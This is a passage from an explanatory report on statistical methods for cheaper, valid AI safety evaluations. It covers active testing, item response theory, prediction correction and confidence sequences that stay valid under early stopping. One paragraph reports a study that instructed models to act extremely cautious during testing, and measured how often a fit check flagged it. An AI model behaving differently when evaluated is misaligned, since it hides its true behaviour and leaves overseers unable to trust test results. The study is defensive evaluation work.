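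In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) designed these weights for choosing training data. The usual correction, dividing by the selection probability alone, fails here because each draw removes a case from the pool. Their first estimator allowed for this but gave too much weight to cases drawn early, even when selection was uniform. With LURE, the expected weight no longer depends on when a case is drawn.

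If the evaluator knew every loss in advance and sampled in proportion to it, a single case would give the exact answer. Real surrogates do much less well. On two fairly simple image-recognition tasks, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling, and on a harder one about half. The surrogate also has to differ from the model under test. When they used one network's own uncertainty to choose the cases, the estimate was worse than with random sampling. An overconfident model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its mistakes because it is often low on cases the model gets wrong.

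### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every case is impractical for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* by giving the surrogate a few worked examples in its prompt and never updating it. They tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Across all combinations of task, model and surrogate, with budgets of up to 400 labels, their method reduced error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even when the target was the 70-billion-parameter model.

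Running an agent on a case usually takes much more time and compute than grading the result. The original method doesn't reduce the number of runs, because it needs the tested model's answer to every case before it can choose which ones to label. Berrada and colleagues found that the surrogate's predictions alone could guide the choice, so the tested model only has to run on the selected cases. They also tried the situation closest to a safety evaluation, in which the correct answers are already known and the aim is to run the model less often. Active testing beat random selection on three of the four tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth. Each task called for one short answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that work for hours.

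The method failed badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model was the surrogate for a target of the same size on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 reviews on which the target had the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled. The failure disappeared when they removed the 136 reviews with the highest losses, about two thirds of which had wrong labels. It probably occurred because both models were confident about the mislabelled reviews, so each review had a small chance of being selected and a large weight if it was, and its wrong label then added a large loss. A grader that occasionally marks safe behaviour as a failure could cause the same problem in a safety evaluation.

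A team usually runs an evaluation only once, so it also needs to estimate the error from that single run. Berrada and colleagues did this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much the average moved. Their nominal 95% intervals for the error contained its true value 88% of the time. In most settings this rose to around 94% after the first 100 cases. A team that has to stop before then has little basis for judging how accurate its estimate is.

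Active testing can do without weights if the surrogate predicts the results of the untested cases. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed this in *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), partly because LURE can't revise its early weights. The first few cases are drawn when the surrogate is least accurate, and their weights stay in the average however much the surrogate improves later. On image recognition, predicting the results gave more accurate estimates than weighting. However, any error in the surrogate's predictions then directly affects the estimate. Berrada and colleagues, who used fixed surrogates that took little compute, found that the approach did much worse than LURE in most of their comparisons.

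### Where the weights fail

Weighting can't correct for a case that had no chance of being chosen. Farquhar and colleagues show that leaving out a group of cases lowers the LURE estimate by exactly the amount those cases contribute to the true rate. In the 1,000-case example, the hard cases contribute 2.0 of the 2.3 percentage points. If the surrogate gave them all a probability of zero, the estimate would centre on 0.3%, however many easy cases the team ran.

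The same problem arises when a team always runs the most alarming remaining case first. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but at each step every other case has no chance of being selected, so the results can't be used to reliably estimate the overall failure rate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a case uniformly at random some of the time and following the preferred rule otherwise, so that every case has some chance of selection.

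A very small chance of selection creates a different problem. Suppose the surrogate wrongly rates one case as safe and gives it a 1-in-10,000 chance on the first draw, instead of the 1 in 1,000 that uniform selection would give. With a budget of 100 cases, its weight would be 9.1. If the case were drawn first and the agent failed it, that failure would add 9.1 percentage points to an estimate that should be 2.3%. The estimate is still right on average, because the case is so rarely drawn, but any single evaluation could be far off.

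Such mismatches seem to be common when models write out their answers. Liu and colleagues applied LURE to four benchmarks of this kind, once measuring uncertainty word by word and once measuring uncertainty about meaning, and neither version beat random sampling on any of them. They attribute this to the weights on individual cases, which magnify every disagreement between the surrogate and the tested model, so they chose strata instead. All the cases in a stratum share one weight, so a wrong prediction about a single case distorts the results much less.

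The last difficulty affects even a plain shuffle. An estimate that is unbiased after any fixed number of cases can be biased if the team uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a team runs shuffled cases until it sees its first failure, then reports one failure divided by the number of runs. With a true rate of 2.3%, the average report would be about 9%, because early failures produce very high rates (a failure on the fifth run gives 20%). The bias can also go the other way. If the team stops after 100 cases when it has seen no failures and otherwise finishes all 1,000, it will report zero about 9% of the time, and its average report will be 2.1%.

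Early stopping causes another problem for LURE because every weight depends on the budget M. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the constants used to combine the draws don't depend on the data, which rules out choosing M after looking at the results. If an outside deadline cuts the run short, the team can recalculate the weights with the number of cases it completed, provided the results didn't influence the deadline.

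### When uniform sampling does as well

The largest reported savings come from a method that also uses earlier models' results. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) predict the new model's result on every question and use the actual runs only to correct the predictions. A question that the model is almost sure to get right or wrong needs little checking, so the ideal probability of selecting a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of answering it correctly. Neyman allocation uses the same quantity. In their experiments, this matched the interval width of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer questions. The intervals are valid when the number of questions is fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues draw questions with replacement, so one can come up twice, and they warn that improvised versions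 without replacement can produce intervals that miss the true value too often.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked whether such savings remain when the evaluator may stop at any time. They used the same kind of predictions but built confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops. They then simulated new models on 500 questions and counted how many questions each selection rule needed before the interval was narrow enough. They compared their main adaptive rule, which picks the questions expected to shrink the interval fastest, with uniform sampling and with two mixtures of adaptive and uniform selection.

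No rule was best for every simulated model, and uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules. In one experiment, Hsu and Shekhar gave the rules the true probability of a correct answer to each question, which no real evaluator would have. The adaptive rule still did much worse than uniform sampling with one of the two types of interval they tested. Uniform sampling also worked well for a simulated model that answered nearly everything correctly. This case resembles a safety evaluation in which failures are rare and the cases look much alike before testing.

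One of Hsu and Shekhar's two explanations is prediction mismatch. Predictions based on earlier models can be wrong about a new one, and each wrong prediction slows the narrowing of the interval. The effect was strongest for intervals built from likelihood ratios. These compare how well the predictions and a rival hypothesis explain each result, so a bad prediction directly reduces the evidence gained. The other type of interval, which treats each result as a bet against possible values of the success rate, was less sensitive to bad predictions but more affected by the second cause, spiky query distributions.

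A query distribution is spiky when a few questions get most of the probability and others get almost none. If one of the unlikely questions comes up, it gets a very large weight. To stay valid, the method therefore has to place small bets on every question, including the ones it draws often, so evidence builds up slowly. This explains how the adaptive rule could lose even with perfect predictions. Hsu and Shekhar derive bounds that include both effects but call the bounds too loose for a precise comparison, so the case rests mainly on the simulations. Those averaged between 16 and 50 runs per setting, and the narrowest interval they aimed for was 5 percentage points wide. A safety team that has to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one needs a much narrower interval.

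Sfyraki and Wang (2026) came to a similar conclusion in a separate study, *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. They studied a procedure that goes through a stream of items and decides for each one whether to obtain its true label or rely on a prediction. The original version gave equal weight to the predictor's uncertainty and a constant probability when making this decision. When Sfyraki and Wang reran it on survey data with the constant probability alone, the intervals became slightly narrower. On two more real datasets and one synthetic one, the intervals were comparable and often narrower.

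Uniform selection ignores the predictions when choosing cases, but the interval calculation can still use them, as it did in Hsu and Shekhar's main comparison. An adaptive rule has to wait for results before it can choose the next case, which is a serious delay if runs take hours or days and the team could otherwise launch hundreds at once. Ling and colleagues add that adaptive selection gives different models different cases, which makes the models' results harder to compare.

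A team with some idea of which cases are hard can use that information cautiously. In the 1,000-case example, it could split the runs halfway between the strata's natural shares (60% easy, 40% hard) and the Neyman shares (33% and 67%), giving about 47% to easy cases and 53% to hard ones. If the labels are right, this reduces the variance by about 20%, compared with 25% under the Neyman shares. If the labels are unrelated to difficulty, the variance rises by only 7% instead of 32%.

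## Using earlier models' results to shorten a test

A developer that runs the same benchmark on every new model builds a table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each case. Many columns look alike. If nearly every model got the same result on case 12 as on case 40, a team short of time can run one and predict the other. The team can use the table to choose which cases to run first and to estimate results for cases it never reached.

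Researchers call shortening a test this way benchmark compression, a term that also covers methods that use no past results. Ling and colleagues warn that how much of a benchmark is redundant depends on which models are in the table of results and what the evaluator wants to know. A subset of the benchmark that preserves the overall ranking of models can still distort the gaps between their scores.

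### Difficulty and discrimination

Most adaptive methods of this kind use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes a case:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the case's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the result is weak evidence of which model is better. In a safety test, passing means behaving safely, and θ is the model's general tendency to do so.

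The evaluator first estimates a and b for every case from the table. For a new model, those values stay fixed and only θ has to be estimated. Computerised adaptive testing starts from a guess at θ, runs the case whose result should improve that guess most, updates the guess and repeats. It chooses each case by its Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how much the result would help in estimating θ. The next table shows this for three invented cases.

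| Case | a | b | Information if θ = 0 | Information if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The test would run case A next if its current estimate of θ were 0, and case C if the estimate were 2. Either way, it would run case B last or nearly last. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with θ = 0, reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take four cases like A or about 57 like C.

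An early application to language models, tinyBenchmarks (2024), used item response theory to choose a fixed set of about 100 questions per benchmark. Later methods choose different questions for each model.

### What adaptive tests save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter formula to public results from 102 models. They then tested six other models on six benchmarks, using between 61 and 94 saved versions of each model from different stages of its training. Among other things, they measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten randomly chosen questions and ordinary scoring, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random questions by ability reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions,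 most of the advantage disappeared, and the three averages were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3.

The adaptive method also avoided mislabelled questions, which had badly misled active testing in the film-review experiment. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. A mislabelled question usually has low discrimination, because strong models are no more likely than weak ones to give the answer marked correct.

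*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger table, with more than 3,000 models and five benchmarks. Its method adds a third parameter for lucky guesses and stops the test when the ability estimate is precise enough, which took between 30 and 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions in the paper's version, 41 adaptively chosen questions gave an average error in θ of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random ones.

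The savings are smaller if the evaluator wants an ordinary score. Li and colleagues converted their ability estimates back into the percentage of correct answers and compared these with the full results:

| Benchmark | Adaptive questions | Average error | Average error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
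| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Adaptive testing therefore needed 41 to 70 questions to replace 100 random ones. This 30–59% reduction is useful, but much smaller than the 90% reduction that Li and colleagues report relative to running the whole benchmark.

The formula above only handles passes and failures, but many graders give a score between 0 and 1, such as a rating of how severe a failure was. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) treat each score as a draw from a bell curve. Its mean μ follows the same kind of formula, and its variance is proportional to μ(1 − μ), so scores vary most on items of medium difficulty. They tested 21 models on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, each time holding out four models and ranking them with about 2% of the items. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 with the full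 results (Kendall's τ, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse), compared with 0.62 for random sampling with the same amount of testing. They estimate that building the table saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

Two groups have tried adaptive testing on safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, collected results from 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of the eight, about ten adaptively chosen cases estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. At 25 cases the advantage was between 4% and 21%, and by 50 cases random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight.

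*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured how well short tests ranked models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 cases covering many kinds of risk, a ranking from six adaptively chosen cases had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random cases. The two methods were about equal by 50 cases. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, random sampling was as good as adaptive testing throughout. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, random sampling reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000.

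These results suggest that adaptive testing helps most when a team can run only a few dozen cases and wants to compare models. A team that can run several hundred cases gains little from it on most of these benchmarks.

### When the new model is unlike the old ones

All these methods assume that the same cases are hard for a new model as for earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues describe how this assumption fails for a model better than any in the table. Questions that every earlier model got wrong all receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the test then can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the table regularly.

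Li and colleagues used ARC, a benchmark of science questions, to measure how error changes when the case parameters come from older models. They estimated the parameters from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. With their strictest precision setting, the average error in θ was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error in the ordinary score was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the random split. These increases are modest, but the later models came from the same public leaderboard as the earlier ones, and a leading developer's next model could differ more from its predecessors.

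Balkır and colleagues found a more serious failure when they built the table from three companies' models and tested models from three others. They compared adaptive testing with a fixed set of the questions that had best separated the earlier models. The fixed set ranked the new models perfectly on five of the nine combinations. On both versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it ranked them in roughly the reverse order, and nothing in its results indicated the error. Adaptive testing did much better there, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.87, because it could adjust the choice of questions as results came in.

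The parameters can also be unreliable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard estimation tools were built for human exams. AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters instead of spreading out evenly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

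Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, found the 25 cases that best distinguished between models in one half, and measured how well the same cases did so in the other. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the cases kept only 28% of their apparent ability to distinguish between models, because many had looked informative by chance. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values, a standard statistical technique, raised the figure to 68%.

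Item response theory may not be necessary. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat the task as an ordinary prediction problem. They choose questions that help predict the full score without duplicating each other, then fit a regression from the results on those questions to the score. On benchmarks marked right or wrong, their two techniques beat every other method they tried. This suggests that the savings come from correlations in the earlier models' results, which many methods can use. A regression still depends on those correlations holding for the new model.

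Ling and colleagues conclude from their survey that the advantage of using past results may shrink when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, and that random sampling can then remain competitive. Random sampling can also be more accurate when the new model is not much more capable. In several comparisons in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), random subsets had a lower average error than Anchor Points, a method that picks representative questions using earlier models' answers. In one comparison, the errors were 3.9 percentage points for random subsets and 5.0 for Anchor Points.

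### Correcting the predictions

A team can use the table without trusting it, by correcting its predictions as Wu and colleagues did. In the simplest version, the team checks them on a random sample of cases and adds the average error back in. With N cases in the file and n in the random sample, the estimate of the failure rate is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Zᵢ − p̂ᵢ)

The first sum covers the whole file, and p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of failure on case i. The second sum covers only the sampled cases, where Zᵢ is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it did not. If the predictions are too low on average, the expected value of the second term equals the shortfall.

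Suppose that earlier models failed 20% of the time on 100 cases in a 1,000-case file and never failed the other 900. The table then predicts 20 failures, or 2.0%. If the new model fails the 100 known problem cases only 10% of the time but fails the other 900 cases 4% of the time, its true failure rate is (10 + 36)/1,000, or 4.6%.

The team runs 200 random cases, which happen to include 25 of the known problem cases, and sees ten failures. A purely predictive method would keep those ten failures and use the table to predict the results of the untested cases. The 800 untested cases include 75 known problem cases, so the method would add 15 failures and report 25 failures in 1,000 cases, or 2.5%.

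With the correction, the team compares the ten failures with the five that the table predicted for the same 200 cases (20% of 25). The difference of five failures is 2.5 percentage points. Adding this to the original 2.0% gives 4.5%, close to the true rate.

The sample's own failure rate, 10 in 200 or 5.0%, would also have been a reasonable estimate. Both estimates have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Because the predictions were so poor, the corrected estimate's variance is about 3% higher than that of the sample's failure rate. It would have been about 18% lower if the new model had behaved as the table predicted. As with strata, bad predictions make the estimate somewhat less precise but do not bias it.

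This protection holds only if the team makes each prediction without using the result that will check it and chooses the checking cases at random. If some cases are more likely to be chosen than others, each correction must be weighted by the inverse of that case's probability of being chosen. Hsu and Shekhar build their betting-based intervals from a weighted version of this formula, and those intervals remain valid even if the predictions are wrong.

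### Failures that no earlier model showed

The usual methods of shortening a test remove cases on which all or nearly all earlier models behaved the same way. Before fitting their formula, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 of 5,255 cases because they had no valid answers or because every model behaved the same way on them. Li and colleagues dropped questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly. This makes sense for comparing models, since a case that every model passes does not help to rank them. But safety teams are often looking for behaviour that previous models did not have, and the shortened test can't detect a new model failing on a dropped case where all its predecessors were safe.

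In the 1,000-case example, an adaptive test would drop the 900 cases with no past failures and run only the other 100. The new model would fail about ten of these on average, compared with the 20 predicted from the table. It would look twice as safe as its predecessors, although its failure rate over the whole file is more than twice theirs.

Balkır and colleagues also exclude items on which weaker models tend to score higher than stronger ones. Such an item may well be mislabelled, but in a safety test it could also measure a hazard that grows as models improve. The filter would remove both kinds of item.

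Past results may also be scarce. A benchmark written for a new hazard has no earlier results, and older benchmarks may have incomplete ones. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes tables in which few models have taken a given test from tables in which different models answered different questions, as happens with adaptive testing.

Even when the table is good, an ability score is not a failure rate. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, notes that two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities if their errors fall on questions with different discrimination. In an example from Li and colleagues, two models both answered 83.3% of questions correctly but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. A release rule that requires fewer than 2% failures can't be checked directly against an ability score, so the team would have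 to convert θ into a failure rate by averaging the predicted chance of failure over every case, which again assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

The converted score may also be too imprecise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-case truthfulness test that estimates full TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for random cases. Both errors are too large to show whether a failure rate is above or below 2%.

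Treating safety as a single ability can also hide opposite kinds of behaviour. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe the eight benchmarks and concluded that no single "safety ability" can summarise them.

Item response theory can help detect when a new model doesn't fit the table. A model that fails easy cases and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of results, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check by instructing models to be extremely cautious during testing. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged at least 80% of runs in which a model was cautious only on certain cases, but just 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout. The check used 196 cases,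 many more than a short adaptive test would contain.

A simpler safeguard is to reserve part of the testing time for randomly chosen cases, as Farquhar and colleagues suggested for active testing. The team draws these cases from the whole file, including those the adaptive method would drop, and mixes them in from the start. If every second case comes from a shuffled list, a team that stops after 200 runs has 100 random cases. The team can use these to make an estimate without the table or to correct the table's predictions. It can spend the other 100 runs on the cases that seem most useful based on past results.

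The reserve limits how wrong the team can be about common failures. If the new model fails 3% of the time across the file, 100 random cases will include at least one failure about 95% of the time. If it fails 0.5% of the time, the chance is only about 39%.

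## Intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops

Shuffling makes the completed cases a fair sample only if the results don't influence when testing stops. In practice, teams watch results arrive and have a reason to stop when the interval looks encouraging. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

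### What repeated looks do to an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look. Each further look adds another chance of a miss. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic calculation in 1969, for normally distributed data and equally spaced looks. The chance that at least one interval misses is 14.2% with five looks, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. If testing never ends, a miss eventually becomes certain, which the statistician Francis Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

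Simulations of model evaluations show errors of a similar size. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared equally good systems, checking an ordinary 95% interval after each batch and stopping as soon as it favoured one system. This rule declared a false winner in 16.38% of 10,000 simulations, compared with 2.5% for a single planned look. *CELEUS* (2026) examined Cer-Eval, an earlier method that stops once its interval is narrow enough. In an artificial test designed to expose its weakness, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval also uses the same results to group the cases and calculate the interval, which its guarantee does not account for.

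### Why the estimate itself is biased

Stopping in response to results also biases the estimate, as in the earlier example of a team that stops at its first failure and reports one failure divided by the number of runs, T. If the true rate is p, the average report is

E[1/T] = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If testing stops at the first failure and the reported rate is one divided by the number of runs, a true failure rate of 1% gives an average reported rate of 4.65%. Fewer than one in ten such tests end within the first ten runs, but those tests report rates between 10% and 100% and account for over 60% of the average.

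A team that knows its stopping rule can sometimes correct for it. If it had planned to stop at the second failure, and that failure came on run T, then 1/(T − 1) would estimate the failure rate correctly on average. A team that stops because the numbers look good enough can't make such a correction, because nobody wrote that rule down. *CELEUS* warns of the same problem with its own weighted estimate. The interval can still be valid, so a team that stops this way should base its claims on the interval.

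### Betting against a hypothesis

The remedy starts with a bet. Suppose the team wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, so the hypothesis to defeat is that the rate is 1% or more. A gambler who believes the rate is really 0.2% starts with $1 and stakes it on every run, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. After each run, her money is multiplied by the probability she gave to the result, divided by the probability under the 1% hypothesis:

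- a clean run multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008
- a failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so she neither gains nor loses on average. If the true rate is higher, she loses on average. At 3%, the average multiplier is about 0.984. Her money can therefore grow steadily only if the hypothesis is false, so the amount she has measures the evidence against the hypothesis.

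Mathematicians call a sequence like this a test supermartingale. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, its expected next value is never higher than its current value, so the gambler's expected money is at most $1 under any stopping rule that uses only the results so far.

One such rule is to stop as soon as she has $20. Let P be the probability that she ever gets there if the hypothesis is true. Her expected money is then at least $20 × P. It cannot be more than $1, so P is at most 1/20, or 5%. The French mathematician Jean Ville published the general result, called Ville's inequality, in 1939. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The team can therefore check after every run and reject the hypothesis if the evidence reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection.

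Sometimes no single bet is fair or unfavourable under every version of a hypothesis. An e-process can handle these cases as well as simpler ones. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as the smallest amount of money across many simultaneous games, one against each version. By definition, if the hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 whenever testing stops. The gambler's money in the example is already an e-process.

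With no failures, her money passes $20 after 373 runs. One failure divides it by five, and she needs about 200 more clean runs to make up the loss. The next table compares bets on other failure rates.

| Failure rate bet on | Clean runs needed to reach 20 | Clean runs to recover from one failure | Evidence grows if the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | cannot recover | only if it is 0 |
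| 0.1% | 332 | 254 | 0.39% |
| 0.2% | 373 | 200 | 0.50% |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 | 0.72% |

A bet on exactly zero needs 299 clean runs, the same as an ordinary test with a fixed sample size, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. The team can therefore check the results whenever it likes without needing extra runs, but the first failure multiplies the evidence by zero and no later result can restore it. The bet on 0.2% needs 74 more clean runs, but a failure doesn't reduce its evidence to zero. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that if the true rate is 0.6%, the evidence against the hypothesis will tend to shrink even though the hypothesis is false.

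The gambler can also divide her stake, because the average of several e-processes is still an e-process. If she puts half on zero and half on 0.2%, she reaches $20 after 326 clean runs. If one run fails, she loses the half on zero and needs 659 clean runs in total, compared with 573 if she had put everything on 0.2%. She must choose the split before seeing any results.

### From one hypothesis to an interval

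To get an interval, the team runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the evidence against them has never reached 20. The true rate drops out only if the evidence against it reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that ever happening to 5%. The resulting intervals form a 95% confidence sequence, which means there is at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate.

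Suppose the gambler bets on a rate one fifth as high as each candidate rate, as she did with 0.2% and 1%. If every run is clean, the upper limits are as follows.

| Clean runs | Upper limit, valid at any stop | Ordinary 95% upper limit, one planned look |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 373 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.30% |

The limit is about a quarter higher than the ordinary one at each point. If run 374 is a failure, the team can still use the 1.0% limit from run 373, because the guarantee covers all the intervals together. To get a lower limit as well as an upper one, the team can split the stake between bets that the failure rate is below the candidate value and bets that it is above.

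Intervals that stay valid however long testing continues also narrow slightly more slowly than ordinary ones, because their width includes an extra factor that grows very slowly with the sample size (*Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments*, 2024). How much wider they are in practice depends on the method. In one simulated experiment in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), the confidence sequence was about twice as wide as an ordinary interval.

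### Planned looks

Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago, because a trial's monitoring committee has to check for harm or clear benefit before the trial ends. They usually use a group-sequential design. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes this design as fixing the number of checks and the sample size at each one. Wider intervals at those checks keep the total chance of error at 5%.

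Stuart Pocock's 1977 design widens every interval by the same factor. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design of 1979 makes early stopping very difficult and leaves the final interval almost unchanged. For five equally spaced looks, the widths relative to an ordinary 95% interval are:

| Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.23 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 1.23 | 1.65 |
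| 60% | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| 80% | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 1.23 | 1.04 |

Both designs assume a fixed schedule. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced error spending, which relaxes that requirement. The team decides in advance how much of the 5% it can use in total by the time it has collected any given share of the data, then calculates the boundary at each look. The dates of the looks can change, as long as the results don't influence them. An evaluation team could therefore add a look because a release was brought forward, but not because the latest results were promising.

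Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, measured how much a team gains by planning when to look at its data. They simulated a trial with up to 200 patients per group and a true difference of 15 percentage points, allowing a 2.5% chance of a false positive. With five looks, an O'Brien–Fleming design detected the difference 87% of the time and an e-process 69%. With 20 looks, the figures were 86% and 72%. The gap almost disappeared when the difference was large and the starting rate was low. When they checked after every pair of patients, the e-process detected the difference 75% of the time and the group-sequential design only 10%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the recalibrated group-sequential boundary had a 4.3% false-positive rate instead of the intended 2.5%. The likely cause is the boundary's normal approximation, which is very poor for the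 first few patients.

The same approximation is a serious problem in safety testing. At a failure rate of 1%, a team expects one failure in its first 100 runs, and a bell curve fits such a small count poorly. Group-sequential plans for rare failures therefore need exact probabilities. Under one such plan, the team checks the results only after 340 and 528 runs, and accepts that the rate is below 1% if there are no failures at the first check or at most one at the second. The total chance of error is just under 5%. The bet on 0.2% needs 373 runs with no failures or 574 with one, so being able to stop at any time requires less than 10% more runs. In this example, the group-sequential plan saves too few runs to justify the risk of a deadline falling between the two checks.

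A team that knows the maximum number of runs it could complete has a third option. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct intervals that are valid at every point between a chosen start and a chosen maximum. These intervals are narrower than a confidence sequence because they don't have to remain valid beyond that maximum. One version is a continuous form of Pocock's design, and another of O'Brien and Fleming's. The intervals' guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples, so they suit common failures better than rare ones.

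### Working through a finite benchmark

So far we have assumed that each run has the same chance of failure. When a benchmark has a fixed number of cases and each is tested once, every result changes how many failures could remain among the untested cases. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows how to use this information to narrow the intervals.

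Suppose the hypothesis is that a fraction m of the N cases would fail. Before draw t, the failure rate among the remaining cases would then have to be

(N × m − failures so far) / (N − t + 1)

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a betting formula that uses this updated rate at every draw. If at least 10 of 1,000 cases would fail and the first 200 are clean, at least 10 failures must be among the remaining 800, so the chance of failure on the next draw is at least 1.25%. Each further clean result is therefore stronger evidence than the last. A bet that no cases fail reaches 20 after 258 clean cases instead of 299, and a bet that two cases fail reaches it after 311 instead of 373. Once the team has tested all 1,000 cases, it knows the failure rate on the file exactly.

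An interval for the file describes only the cases in it. *CELEUS* builds a confidence sequence for the file and then widens it to cover the larger population that the cases came from. The extra margin on each side is √(ln(2/α₂)/(2N)), where N is the number of cases in the file and α₂ is the part of the error allowance reserved for this step. If α₂ is 2.5%, the margin is 0.4 percentage points for one of the paper's benchmarks, which has 127,600 cases. For a file of 1,000 cases it is 4.7 points, which is too wide to support a claim about a 1% failure rate. The formula is cautious because it allows for any kind of score. For pass/fail results, exact binomial probabilities give a narrower interval. If a complete run of 1,000 cases has 10 failures, the ordinary 95% interval for similar cases outside the file is 0.5% to 1.8%.

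*CELEUS* also uses a smaller model to predict each result and favours cases where the prediction is likely to be wrong. On three text benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer labelled cases than a standard betting method to obtain an interval 5 percentage points wide. It reduced only the number of labels, because the tested model first had to answer every question, as in the original form of active testing.

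### Intervals that use predictions from earlier models

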